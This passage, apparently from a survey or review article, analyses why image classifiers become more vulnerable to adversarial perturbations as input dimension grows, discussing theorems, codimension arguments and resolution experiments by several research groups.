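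With more copies, the leftover part makes up more of the starting weights. If the starting weights have variance 1/d and g directions are unused, the leftover part of a neuron's weight vector has a squared length of about g/d. That is 0.75 for digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels and 0.94 at 112 × 112. The leftover part therefore approaches a complete random weight vector, for which vulnerability grows as √d. This is one reason ordinary training can miss the robust solution of averaging the copies.

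The argument is exact only for a layer in which each neuron has a separate weight for every pixel. In a convolutional layer, each update combines small image patches, so only patterns orthogonal to every patch stay frozen. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues spaced out the convolutions for their enlarged CIFAR-10 images, so each filter took at most one pixel from any block, and copying pixels created no new frozen patterns in the filter. Frozen first-layer weights therefore don't directly explain the √d growth they measured.

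### A theorem for trained two-layer networks

Melamed and colleagues used the frozen weights to prove that adversarial examples remain after training in one simple case. Their network has a single hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. Training changes only the first layer, whose weights start with variance 1/d, while the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m. The training set can contain any number of images, with any labels, as long as they all lie in a flat subspace that leaves g directions unused.

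They first bounded the gradient of the network's output in the unused directions. If half the neurons are active and nearly all directions are unused, its length is at least about 0.5 with high probability, whatever the training images look like within the subspace. But a large gradient doesn't guarantee a label change, because the set of active neurons may change along the way. Their main theorem therefore constructs a perturbation that reverses the label, with an ℓ2 norm of at most

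8√2 · N · (m/a) · √(d/g)

N is the size of the network's output for the clean image, and a is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the image's label.

The construction adds up the leftover parts of all the neurons' weight vectors, with a minus sign for neurons that support the label. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so each neuron's leftover part has a large dot product with its own term in the sum and only small ones with the other terms. Adding the sum to the image raises the input of every opposing neuron and lowers that of every supporting one. The same pattern works for every image in the subspace, and only its sign and length depend on the image. The factor √(d/g) appears here because the leftover weights are random within the unused subspace. It also appears in Godfrey and colleagues' experiments with ℓ2 attacks confined to a random subspace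 of g dimensions.

If a typical pixel value is about 1, the image has an ℓ2 norm of about √d. Melamed and colleagues estimate that N is at most about (log d)² for the images closest to the boundary, since training practically stops once the outputs are that large. By this estimate, the perturbation becomes negligible relative to the image as d grows.

The guarantee is weak at the sizes of real images. If N = 1, a quarter of the neurons are active and opposed, and nearly all directions are unused, the bound is about 45, compared with image norms of 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for an ImageNet crop. The proof also requires g to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which limits the network to at most eight hidden neurons at CIFAR-10's size and about 200 at ImageNet's. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a limitation of their technique.

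They analysed two remedies, both of which shrink the leftover weights:

- **Smaller starting weights.** If the starting variance is 1/(2d²) instead of 1/d, the gradient in the unused directions is at most 1/√d. A label change in those directions then takes a perturbation about as long as the image itself.
- **ℓ2 regularisation, or weight decay.** This has the same effect once (1 − ηλ)^T has fallen to 1/√(2d). With ηλ = 0.00001, that takes about 370,000 steps at d = 784 and 630,000 at d = 150,528, so the training time needed grows only with the logarithm of d.

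The second result probably explains part of the benefit that Galloway and colleagues got from weight decay on enlarged digits.

The paper's first experiment tested the case of two copied pixels. Seven training points lay on the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the researchers trained every layer of a network with 100 hidden neurons from standard starting weights. The decision boundary ran close to the points in the direction in which the data did not vary. Dividing the starting weights by three, or adding weight decay, moved the boundary much further away. A five-layer network behaved the same way.

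A larger experiment tested attacks in the unused directions and attacks within the data's subspace separately, using three-layer networks on two datasets with 784 inputs: random points from a 28-dimensional sphere, and MNIST digits reduced to their 32 directions of greatest variance. With smaller starting weights in the first layer, PGD had to move inputs farther to change their classification, both when it was limited to the unused directions and when it was unrestricted. Smaller starting weights had almost no effect on attacks within the data's subspace. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but reducing MNIST to 32 directions removed all variation in the others. In the original digits, many of those directions vary a little, so training does change the corresponding weights, though slowly. Melamed and colleagues left the case of curved data open.

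### Offsets that training does learn

Haldar and colleagues object that the leftover weights stop mattering if training runs for long enough. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights without limit. The leftover part stays the same size, so it becomes negligible in comparison. They report that experiments on simulated and real data supported this argument, but they accept that the starting weights still matter in practice because real training runs for a limited time.

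Their own explanation requires some variation outside the main directions of the data. In their model, the images form clusters, and each cluster has a small random offset that extends into all d directions. Because every image in a cluster shares the offset, the network learns weights that respond to it. On clean images these weights only add a constant, but an attacker can change the offset without changing anything a person would use to recognise the image.

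Two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence provably classify clean images from the same clusters correctly with high probability, however large the gap between d and the intrinsic dimension. But as the gap grows, the perturbation needed to change the label shrinks in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and tends to zero in the ℓ∞ norm.

Part of the ℓ∞ result follows from how the model enlarges the data. The model preserves ℓ2 distances, so an image keeps roughly the same ℓ2 norm as d grows, and its pixel values shrink as 1/√d. A perturbation that always made up the same fraction of the image would therefore also have an ℓ∞ norm that tends to zero. Real images don't become dimmer when they have more pixels.

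Haldar and colleagues conclude that increasing resolution without adding useful detail makes a classifier more vulnerable. Their theorem does not quite establish this when the extra pixels are exact copies of existing ones, because the images then have no offsets in the unused directions. The theorem fits better when the extra pixels carry faint traces associated with a class, such as a pattern left by the camera that took one group of photographs.

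### More directions than the training set can cover

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, studied the same gap, which geometers call the codimension, and argued that it also weakens adversarial training. To resist every ℓ2 perturbation up to ε, a classifier has to be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the data. The tube has d dimensions even if the data have only two. In their idealised version of adversarial training, the classifier is certain to be correct only in balls of radius ε around the training images. With a fixed number of training images and k-dimensional data, the share of the tube's volume inside those balls shrinks roughly as

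(2π/g)^(k/2)

They tested this on two parallel square planes, 20 units wide and 2 units apart, with one class on each. The points had extra inputs that were always zero, and 450 training points covered both planes. By the theorem, balls of radius 1 around these points fill at most 3.5% of the tube at d = 102 and 0.7% at d = 502.

A point outside the balls is not necessarily an error, since a network may generalise correctly from them. In the experiment it often didn't. After adversarial training with ε = 1, attacks still succeeded with smaller perturbations, and the size they needed fell as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points helped, mainly at low codimension. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no errors with the original 450 points at any codimension. The data were therefore sufficient for a robust classifier.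 (Nearest neighbours are no general cure, as an attack designed for them did succeed on MNIST.)

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found a similar trend with ordinary training on two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3 and 1,000 training points on each. As they added inputs that were always zero, robustness to ℓ2 attacks, averaged over 20 networks, fell steadily. The argument about frozen weights applies exactly here, because a weight on an input that is always zero has a gradient of zero.

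They also measured the directions of the perturbations on the circles. In codimension 1, 88% of them were within 10° of perpendicular to the data, and the figures for codimensions 10, 100 and 500 were 97%, 96% and 93%. A random perturbation would be that close about 11% of the time in codimension 1, 41% in codimension 10, 92% in codimension 100 and over 99.9% in codimension 500, because almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a circle when the codimension is high. Only the results for codimensions 1 and 10 therefore show clearly that adversarial perturbations tend to point off the data.

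### High intrinsic dimension as the cause

In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017) attributed greater vulnerability to data that vary in more dimensions. This seems to contradict the codimension argument, because at a fixed d, a higher intrinsic dimension means fewer unused directions.

The two claims can both be true because they concern different errors. The errors that Gilmer and colleagues found lay on the spheres, which have 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so the codimension was only 1. The concentric circles are one-dimensional, and a network can classify every point on them correctly while still making errors just off them. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) cites earlier work in which adversarial examples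 on the data manifold were ordinary generalisation errors. A large enough test set can in principle reveal errors of that kind, but it cannot reveal errors off the manifold if it contains only clean images.

The claims differ in what they predict for larger images. Enlarging images by copying pixels leaves the intrinsic dimension of the data unchanged, so only the unused directions can account for any increase in vulnerability. Photographs with higher resolution may increase both the intrinsic dimension and the number of unused directions, so an experiment that varies resolution cannot separate the two causes unless it also measures the intrinsic dimension.

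### The regions that networks assign to classes

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the dimension of what they call a network's perceptual manifold, rather than the dimension of the data. The manifold for a class contains every possible input to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9, whether or not a person would recognise anything in it.

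To sample it, they started from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the probability of the chosen class, keeping all values between 0 and 1. They stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9. After collecting up to a million such images, they computed the variances λ₁, …, λ_d along the principal directions of the sample, and from these the participation ratio:

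(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

The participation ratio is 10 if the sample varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and d if it varies equally in all d directions. Directions with little variance add little to the ratio, so a set of images can have a participation ratio of 10 even though a flat subspace would need many more than ten dimensions to contain most of the images' variance.

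| Network and images | d | Participation ratio, network's class | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

Both networks had ordinary training and a robust accuracy of 0%. For ImageNet, the researchers lowered the probability threshold to 0.8 and measured nine classes. The two-nearest-neighbour method also gave a large gap for CIFAR-10, at least 500 dimensions against about 20. Its estimates are lower bounds because a million samples are far too few to cover so many dimensions.

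Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks assign exponentially more images to a class than people would, and that these regions fill so much of the input space that every image lies close to all of them. They illustrate the second step with an ellipsoid of k dimensions placed at random in a d-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

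(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius. The first term comes from the d − k directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the difference between two random values from 0 to 1 has a mean square of 1/6. At CIFAR-10's size, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions and about 50 for one with all 3,072.

The direction of the effect is clear, but the distances are too large to explain adversarial examples. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared ℓ2 distance of at most 3, far below 50. In the study, one adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. By the formula, even the largest of these regions would be at a squared distance of at least 9, so the standard attack could not reach it. The model also does not predict that larger images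 are more vulnerable if k stays small, because a 20-dimensional ellipsoid lies at a per-pixel error of about 1/6 from a random point at any image size.

The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell, to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the squared distance from a noise image to the region rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise across networks. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. In a few classes of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, with participation ratios of roughly 80 to 140, some of the sampled images looked like a horse, a dog or a deer.

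### What the sampling and the correlations can establish

Strictly speaking, the region has d dimensions for every network. The probability is a continuous function of the image, so from any point inside the region, a small enough step in any direction keeps it above 0.9. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the sampled images are spread, and that depends on where the sampling starts. A million images of unaltered noise would themselves give an estimate of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and 131,000 at ImageNet's. (The estimates fall short of d because the sample is finite.)

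For ordinary networks, the reported ratios are nearly those of the starting noise, because the sampling had barely moved the images before the network became confident. This shows that confident regions lie close to almost any noise image. But it also makes the correlation between dimension and distance much less informative, since both depend on how far the sampling moves the noise.

The same seems true of CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Its participation ratio was above 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and equally high for a string of random letters. A score of 0.6 counted as a confident match, although photographs that fit a simple caption typically score about 0.3.

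The choice of threshold may also exaggerate the trend across networks. When robust CIFAR-10 networks classify a test image correctly, they typically give its class a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give at least 95%. Using the same threshold of 0.9 for every network therefore selects unusual inputs for the robust networks and normal ones for the others. The sampling procedure also varied, because the more robust networks sometimes needed added noise or momentum. It failed for one class in each of two networks, and the study left out networks whose gradients were too uninformative to follow. These problems are unlikely to reverse such a large difference, but a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence would give a fairer comparison.

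Even a perfect correlation would not establish the cause. Adversarial training makes a network's probabilities change more slowly as the image changes, so it should lengthen the path from noise to a confident answer whether or not dimension itself affects robustness. Other properties also change along with robustness. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has neurons by letting them overlap. When they directly increased superposition in small artificial networks, vulnerability rose. Adversarial training reduced superposition in those networks, and apparently also in the 18-layer ResNet18, where they could measure it only indirectly. They acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in ResNet18 and so could not test its effect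 on robustness there. Salvatore and colleagues did no comparable intervention on dimension, as none of their networks had been trained to reduce it.

Higher input dimension does not increase the vulnerability of the robust classifier that averages each block of copied pixels before labelling an enlarged digit. At 56 × 56 pixels, its class regions extend freely in all 2,352 unused directions, because changes in those directions don't affect the averages. Images sampled from noise would have most of their noise in those directions. The classifier is still as robust per pixel as the small-digit classifier inside it, so a class region can extend through thousands of extra dimensions without bringing errors any closer to the digit images.

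## The same photographs at four resolutions

Experiments with enlarged digits can isolate a mechanism, but the extra pixels in a sharper photograph carry real detail that enlarging a digit doesn't add. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore shrank three collections of large images to four sizes each and trained separate networks at every size.

### Three tasks and 192 networks

- **VegSeed** has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds, 300 for each of 15 kinds.
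- **Food-30** has 15,000 photographs of food, 500 for each of 30 dishes.
- **ResynthDB** has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the network has to name which of ten generators made each one. The label doesn't depend on what the image shows, so the network has to rely on faint traces that the generator leaves.

All the originals were at least 512 × 512 pixels. The researchers reduced them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, which gives an input dimension d of 12,288, 49,152, 196,608 and 480,000, a 39-fold increase overall. They used 80% of each collection for training and 10% for testing, with the same split at every size.

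The researchers used four network designs. They took MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50, three convolutional networks already trained to classify ImageNet, and trained them further on the new images. The fourth design keeps CLIP's image encoder unchanged and adds a small new classifier on top.

Each design came in four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one that compresses every image as a JPEG before classifying it, and one that first passes every image through a denoising network. Four designs, four versions, four image sizes and three tasks make 192 networks, each of which processed images of only one size.

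### The smallest change that worked

*AttackBench* (2024) lists PGD among the attacks that work within a fixed budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues adapted PGD to search for the smallest successful perturbation instead. They set the budget so high that the projection step never changed the perturbation, took small steps, and stopped as soon as the network gave a wrong label. The perturbation at that point was their estimate of the smallest one.

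Any error in the estimate makes it too large, because following the slope of the loss does not always give the shortest path to the boundary. If the attack overestimates more at some image sizes than at others, part of any trend across sizes comes from the attack. The researchers reduced this risk by allowing up to 5,000 steps and tuning the step length.

They summarised each network by its MSE90, the per-pixel error within which the attack succeeds on at least 90% of the images that the network had classified correctly. With 1,000 such images, sorted from the most fragile to the least, MSE90 is the error needed for the 900th. It therefore describes fairly resistant images, not typical ones. The following values, in millionths, are for the most robust of the 16 networks at each size:

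| Task | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold |
| Food | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold |
| Generator tracing | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 23-fold |

The decline also appeared in networks other than the best ones. On food and generator tracing, per-pixel error fell at almost every step up in size for all 32 combinations of design and version. The two exceptions were both MobileNets on generator tracing, where the error rose by 9% in one case and by less than 1% in the other. The best networks also became easier to attack at success rates other than 90%.

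For seeds, most of the fall came between the two smallest sizes, where the most robust design also changed from EfficientNet to ResNet-50. The seed test set has only 450 images, so the exact factor deserves little weight. For food, ResNet-50 with adversarial training was the most robust network at every size.

For that network, the root-mean-square change per colour value fell from 4.5 brightness levels at 64 pixels to 1.9 at 400. Much smaller changes fooled the undefended networks. At the largest size, a change of 0.06 of a level fooled an undefended ResNet-50 for generator tracing. Rounding would erase a change that small if it were spread evenly.

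### The same results as ℓ2 distances

The paper compares image sizes by per-pixel error alone. Multiplying its MSE90 values by d and taking the square root converts them to ℓ2 distances, which give a different picture:

| Task and network | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, MobileNet, ordinary | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Food, ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
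| Food, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| Generator tracing, EfficientNet, ordinary | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Generator tracing, ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Generator tracing, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

On food, the ℓ2 distance was larger at 400 pixels than at 64 for all 16 combinations of design and version. On generator tracing, it grew for every EfficientNet and CLIP network, but for MobileNet and ResNet-50 it shrank in seven of eight cases and stayed the same in the eighth. On seeds, the distance for the most robust networks was 2.9 at 64 pixels, 2.2 at 128, 3.8 at 256 and 4.6 at 400.

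The food networks all lie between two reference cases. In the random networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, among others, analysed, the ℓ2 distance stays about the same as images grow, so per-pixel error would fall 39-fold between the smallest and largest sizes here. A classifier that averages copied pixels keeps its per-pixel error, and its ℓ2 distance would grow 6.25-fold, in proportion to image width. MobileNet with ordinary training, whose per-pixel error fell 28-fold, is close to the random networks, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is roughly midway between the two cases on a logarithmic scale.

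Whether the larger images are more vulnerable depends on how the perturbation is measured. By per-pixel error, they are more vulnerable on all three tasks. By ℓ2 distance, the larger food images are less vulnerable, and the result for generator tracing depends on the network. The experiment did not measure robust accuracy at a fixed ℓ∞ budget, which also depends on how evenly the damaging changes are spread.

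Generator tracing is the only task on which some networks became easier to fool at higher resolution even by ℓ2 distance, most likely because of the kind of detail that the extra pixels add. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension has a stronger effect where the classifier relies on weak cues. Shrinking an image to 64 pixels presumably removes many of a generator's fine traces, so a network for small images has to use coarser evidence, and fooling it takes a larger change. A network for large images can use the fine traces, which makes it vulnerable to small changes that alter them.

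### What else changed with image size

Holding the photographs fixed removes the worst problem of comparing MNIST with ImageNet, but several other things still varied.

One of them is the set of images used to calculate each MSE90. Networks for small images typically had lower accuracy before any attack. Because MSE90 includes only the images that a network classifies correctly, the 64-pixel measurement may use easier images, which probably lie further from the decision boundary. That would exaggerate the decline. Using only the test images that the networks classify correctly at all four sizes would remove this bias.

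The researchers also found that networks for large images can label more of the test set correctly under very small perturbations, because they are more accurate on unperturbed images. Under larger perturbations, the networks for small images label more of it correctly.

The three convolutional designs were pre-trained on ImageNet, and each started from the same weights at all four image sizes. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) found that running a network on larger images than it was trained on skews the statistics of its internal activations. A 2020 follow-up with the same main title recommends retraining the classifier or a few top layers at the new size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fine-tuned at every size, so the mismatch is probably not severe. But ImageNet networks usually train on crops of about 224 pixels, so the 64-pixel networks had further to adapt than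 the others, and nobody knows how that affects the distance to the nearest error. Training from random weights would settle the question, but 3,600 seed photographs are few for that.

CLIP resizes every image to 224 × 224 before encoding it, so the encoder's input dimension is 150,528 at all four resolutions. Yet the undefended version's per-pixel error fell 6.5-fold on food and 26-fold on generator tracing, so the number of inputs to the network can't be the cause. If the attack alters the image before the resizing, the remaining candidates are the amount of detail in the image and the number of values the attacker controls.

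The step from 256 to 400 pixels is telling here, because both sizes shrink to the same 224 pixels and should end up with similar detail. CLIP's ℓ2 distance hardly moved, from 0.47 to 0.54 on food and from 0.158 to 0.154 on generator tracing, while per-pixel error fell by a factor of 1.8 and 2.6. A change of nearly the same total size was simply averaged over 2.4 times as many values. (Bilinear reduction gives some pixels more weight than others, so the attacker may be able to leave many of the additional ones almost untouched.)

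During training, the attack took at most 200 steps of 0.01. If each step has an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual in an ℓ2 attack, the training examples were never more than 2 units from the originals, whatever the image size. An evenly spread perturbation of that length changes each value by 4.6 brightness levels at 64 pixels and by 0.7 at 400. To keep the change per pixel the same, the limit would have had to rise to 12.5 at 400 pixels. The networks for large images were therefore trained on much weaker attacks per pixel, which may explain part of their decline in per-pixel error.

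The generator-tracing results fit that explanation. Adversarial training raised MobileNet's MSE90 9.5-fold at 64 pixels and only 2.6-fold at 400 pixels. But on food images, the benefit for ResNet-50 grew from 23-fold to 33-fold. A weak training budget also can't explain the decline in networks that had no adversarial training.

**JPEG compression and denoising.** JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a tiny change in the input usually leaves a rounded number unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Unless an attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation, the defence looks stronger than it is. The paper does not explain how the attack handled the compression or the denoising.

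Only one of the twelve best results depends on this, but it is important. For generator tracing at 400 pixels, the most robust network was CLIP with JPEG compression. Without the two pre-processing defences, the best would be EfficientNet with adversarial training, at 1.49 millionths. The fall from 64 to 400 pixels would then be 48-fold instead of 23-fold, and the best network's ℓ2 distance would shrink slightly, from 0.93 to 0.85, instead of growing to 1.2.

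The training set was the same size at every resolution, which is a proper control, but it gave the food networks about one training image per input value at 64 pixels and one for every 40 at 400. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that a fixed training set covers less of the surrounding space as dimension rises, so some decline in robustness would be expected from this alone. The experiment cannot show whether more photographs would reverse it.

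### How small a share of the cube the classes fill

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also asked whether the theorems about evenly spread classes apply to their images. For each class they found the principal directions of variation and enclosed all the images in a box aligned with those directions. From the volume of the box they computed

λ = −ln(volume) / d

so that the box fills a share exp(−λd) of the cube. A class is localised if λ stays above zero as d grows. Equivalently, exp(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's widths. A λ of 0.80 corresponds to a mean width of 0.45, and a λ of 2.91 to 0.05.

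A class of 300 photographs fits into a flat subspace of at most 299 dimensions, where any box has a volume of zero. To get a usable estimate, the researchers made at least 30,000 versions of each class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They also worked at smaller sizes, up to 96 × 96 pixels, for the same reason.

| Task | λ, average class, 32 pixels | λ, average class, 96 pixels | λ, whole collection, 32 pixels | λ, whole collection, 96 pixels |
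|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| Generator tracing | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

λ rose with resolution, so the share of the cube that a class fills shrinks even faster than exponentially. The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues would gain force at higher resolution only if λ shrank towards zero. With λ at 1.53, the food average for 64 × 64 pixels, the theorem guarantees nothing until the per-pixel error reaches about 0.49, a root-mean-square change of 70% of the brightness range. The most robust food network of that size was fooled at an error more than 1,500 times smaller, so the theorem doesn't explain why these networks are fragile.

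The growth in λ is probably somewhat exaggerated. With only 30,000 images in 27,648 dimensions, the narrowest directions look narrower in the sample than they are. For independent Gaussian samples, this would raise λ by about 0.4 between 32 and 96 pixels, while the measured rise was 1.4 to 2.1. The images are altered versions of a few hundred originals, so they are far from independent, and the true bias could be larger. The researchers present the altered images as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. However, the box fits the images loosely, and they surely fill much less of the cube than the box does.

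Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are localised, but this condition is easy to meet. If their argument is applied to the cube, and attacks keep every pixel within its range, resisting ℓ2 changes that average 8/255 per pixel requires a λ of only about 0.14. The classes must also lie apart, which is a harder condition and one that λ does not measure. Much of the localisation in the table is common to the whole collection. The average class adds only 0.24 to λ for generator tracing at 96 pixels, and 0.60 for seeds. Natural images as a whole occupy a tiny part of the cube, as do generated ones, but the classes could still be close together within it.

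### Attacks that aim for a particular label

So far, any wrong label counted as a success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, such as "pizza" for a photograph of macarons. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. Suppose that the classifier gives the target label to at least a share V₀ of the cube. That region may be much smaller than half the cube, so the usual argument doesn't apply to it directly. But enlarging it by an ℓ2 distance of

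ε₀ = √( ln(1/V₀) / π )

is enough to make it fill at least half, and from there the proof continues as before. Choosing the label therefore adds at most ε₀ to the distance that the theorem guarantees. For V₀ = 1/30 this is 1.04, and even for a region that fills a millionth of the cube it is 2.1.

The extra ℓ2 distance needed for a targeted perturbation does not depend on d. Spread evenly, an extra distance of 1.04 adds 2.4 brightness levels per value at 64 pixels per side and 0.4 at 400. If the untargeted per-pixel error stays fixed as d grows, the untargeted ℓ2 distance grows as √d. The constant extra distance becomes negligible by comparison, so the ratio of targeted to untargeted error tends to 1.

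The theorem requires the peak density of the class to stay bounded, an assumption the localisation estimates have just undermined. It also requires that no label's share of the cube shrink towards zero as d grows. The paper treats this second condition as reasonable because the shares average one over the number of classes. But one label's share could still be tiny, and nearly all of the cube consists of noise that no training image resembles.

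Their measurements do not depend on the theorem. They attacked the most robust networks again, once for each target label, and divided the per-pixel error needed for 90% success by the untargeted figure:

| Task | Average target, 64 pixels | Average target, 400 pixels | Hardest target, 64 pixels | Hardest target, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 3.8 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Food | 3.6 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
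| Generator tracing | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

These are ratios of squared distances, so the targeted perturbation at these two sizes was about 1.5 to 2 times as long for an average target and about 1.8 to 2.5 times as long for the hardest. Targeted attacks became easier per pixel as images grew, and they were possible for every pair of original and target labels.

The ratio fell on seeds and food, as expected from the theorem. On generator tracing, it dropped to 2.3 at 128 pixels and then rose. The researchers attribute this to the tiny perturbations at large image sizes, which make ratios unstable, but the most robust design also changed twice as resolution increased.

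The paper also cites the shrinking difference between targeted and untargeted per-pixel error. This is weaker evidence, because both errors fall as d grows. In ℓ2 terms, the additional distance needed to reach an average target on food rose from 1.7 at 64 pixels to 3.2 at 400, though it fell as a share of the attack's total distance.

### Other experiments with resized images

Haldar and colleagues ran a smaller test that supplies the missing ℓ∞ measurement. They scaled ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches to 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side and trained a ResNet-18 at each size with 30 random seeds. Clean accuracy was about 99%, so differences in it should matter much less than in the larger study. The networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to PGD with ℓ∞ budgets of up to 16/255.

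They also estimated the intrinsic dimension at each size. One method gave 12 at all three sizes, and the other two gave estimates that rose only from 20.9 to 22.8 and from 28.9 to 31.3, while d grew 25-fold. They attribute the vulnerability to the unused directions. The estimates are consistent with that explanation, but methods based on distances between whole images may miss fine texture, because it contributes little to those distances. The larger networks may still be responding to that texture.

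In another experiment, they surrounded MNIST digits with a border of uniform grey pixels, which adds inputs without detail and leaves the digits and all distances between images unchanged. As the border widened, the attack needed a smaller ℓ2 perturbation to reduce accuracy to a low level, until the effect levelled off. With the food photographs, the ℓ2 distance grew instead, but a border adds only directions in which the images never vary.

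In some experiments, robustness first rose with image size and then fell, rather than declining steadily. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, found this pattern under FGSM, a randomised variant of FGSM, and PGD. They used bilinear interpolation to resize MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and trained undefended convolutional networks. They measured robustness as the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after each attack.

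They suspect that networks for very small images overfit, and note that these networks also had lower clean accuracy. They recommend resizing images to a suitable intermediate size.

This does not necessarily conflict with the results of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. Their smallest images were 64 pixels wide, so their larger study could not have shown a peak below that width. Sun and colleagues started with images only 28 or 32 pixels wide. Shrinking these images removed much of what distinguishes one class from another, and enlarging them added pixels but no detail.

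The smallest images showed no such loss of robustness under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation instead of using up a fixed budget. That search is closer to how Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured MSE90, so the choice of attack may explain some of the disagreement.

Sun and colleagues trained ordinary networks on growing subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and then added images from a generative model. As the data increased, robustness first fell and then recovered, with the recovery coming latest for CIFAR-10, the most complex of the three. If higher resolution also makes a task more complex, a fixed number of photographs could be enough for robustness to start recovering at 64 pixels but not at 400. The recovery may be partly an illusion, because the networks' gradients nearly vanished as their confidence grew,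 which hampers attacks that follow the gradient. The recovery also came later under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

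## Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers at different resolutions

Sun and colleagues found that robustness recovers only with enough training data, and the amount needed might grow with the input dimension d. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that, for an artificial task, a robust classifier needs about √d times as many training examples as one that only has to be accurate. For an ImageNet crop, √d is 388. If photographs behaved like this task, adversarial training on a fixed training set should fail sooner with larger images. In experiments on ImageNet, the opposite mostly happened, at least for moderate increases in size.

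### Why robust learning can need √d times more examples

In the artificial task, each image is a fixed pattern plus noise:

x = y·θ + noise

The label y is +1 or −1, and the pattern θ has d entries of typical size 1. The noise is independent at every pixel and has standard deviation σ = c·d^(1/4), where c is a small constant.

One labelled example is enough for ordinary learning with a linear classifier whose weights are w = y·x. On a new image, the pattern contributes about d to the score, while the product of the two noise terms has a standard deviation of σ²√d = c²·d. If c is small, the sign of the score is right at least 99% of the time.

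An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift that score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the shift is roughly ε·d·σ, which exceeds d once ε is above about 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise to σ/√n, so the shift stays below d if n is at least about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every method has an expected error rate of almost one half under attack. Because so few noisy examples give little information about θ, the best estimate of θ is a pattern weak enough to fit within the attacker's perturbation limit. If the attacker subtracts this pattern from images of one class and adds it to images of the other, no one who has seen only those examples can tell the two classes apart.

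The √d comes from the model's assumption that the noise σ grows as d^(1/4), which keeps ordinary learning about equally hard at every image size. The noise at each pixel is therefore 2.6 times as large at ImageNet's d as at CIFAR-10's. If σ stayed fixed as images grew, the same calculation would require about ε²σ² examples at any d. There is no obvious reason for the noise in real photographs to grow with resolution in this way. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also strongly correlated, whereas the model gives each pixel independent noise.

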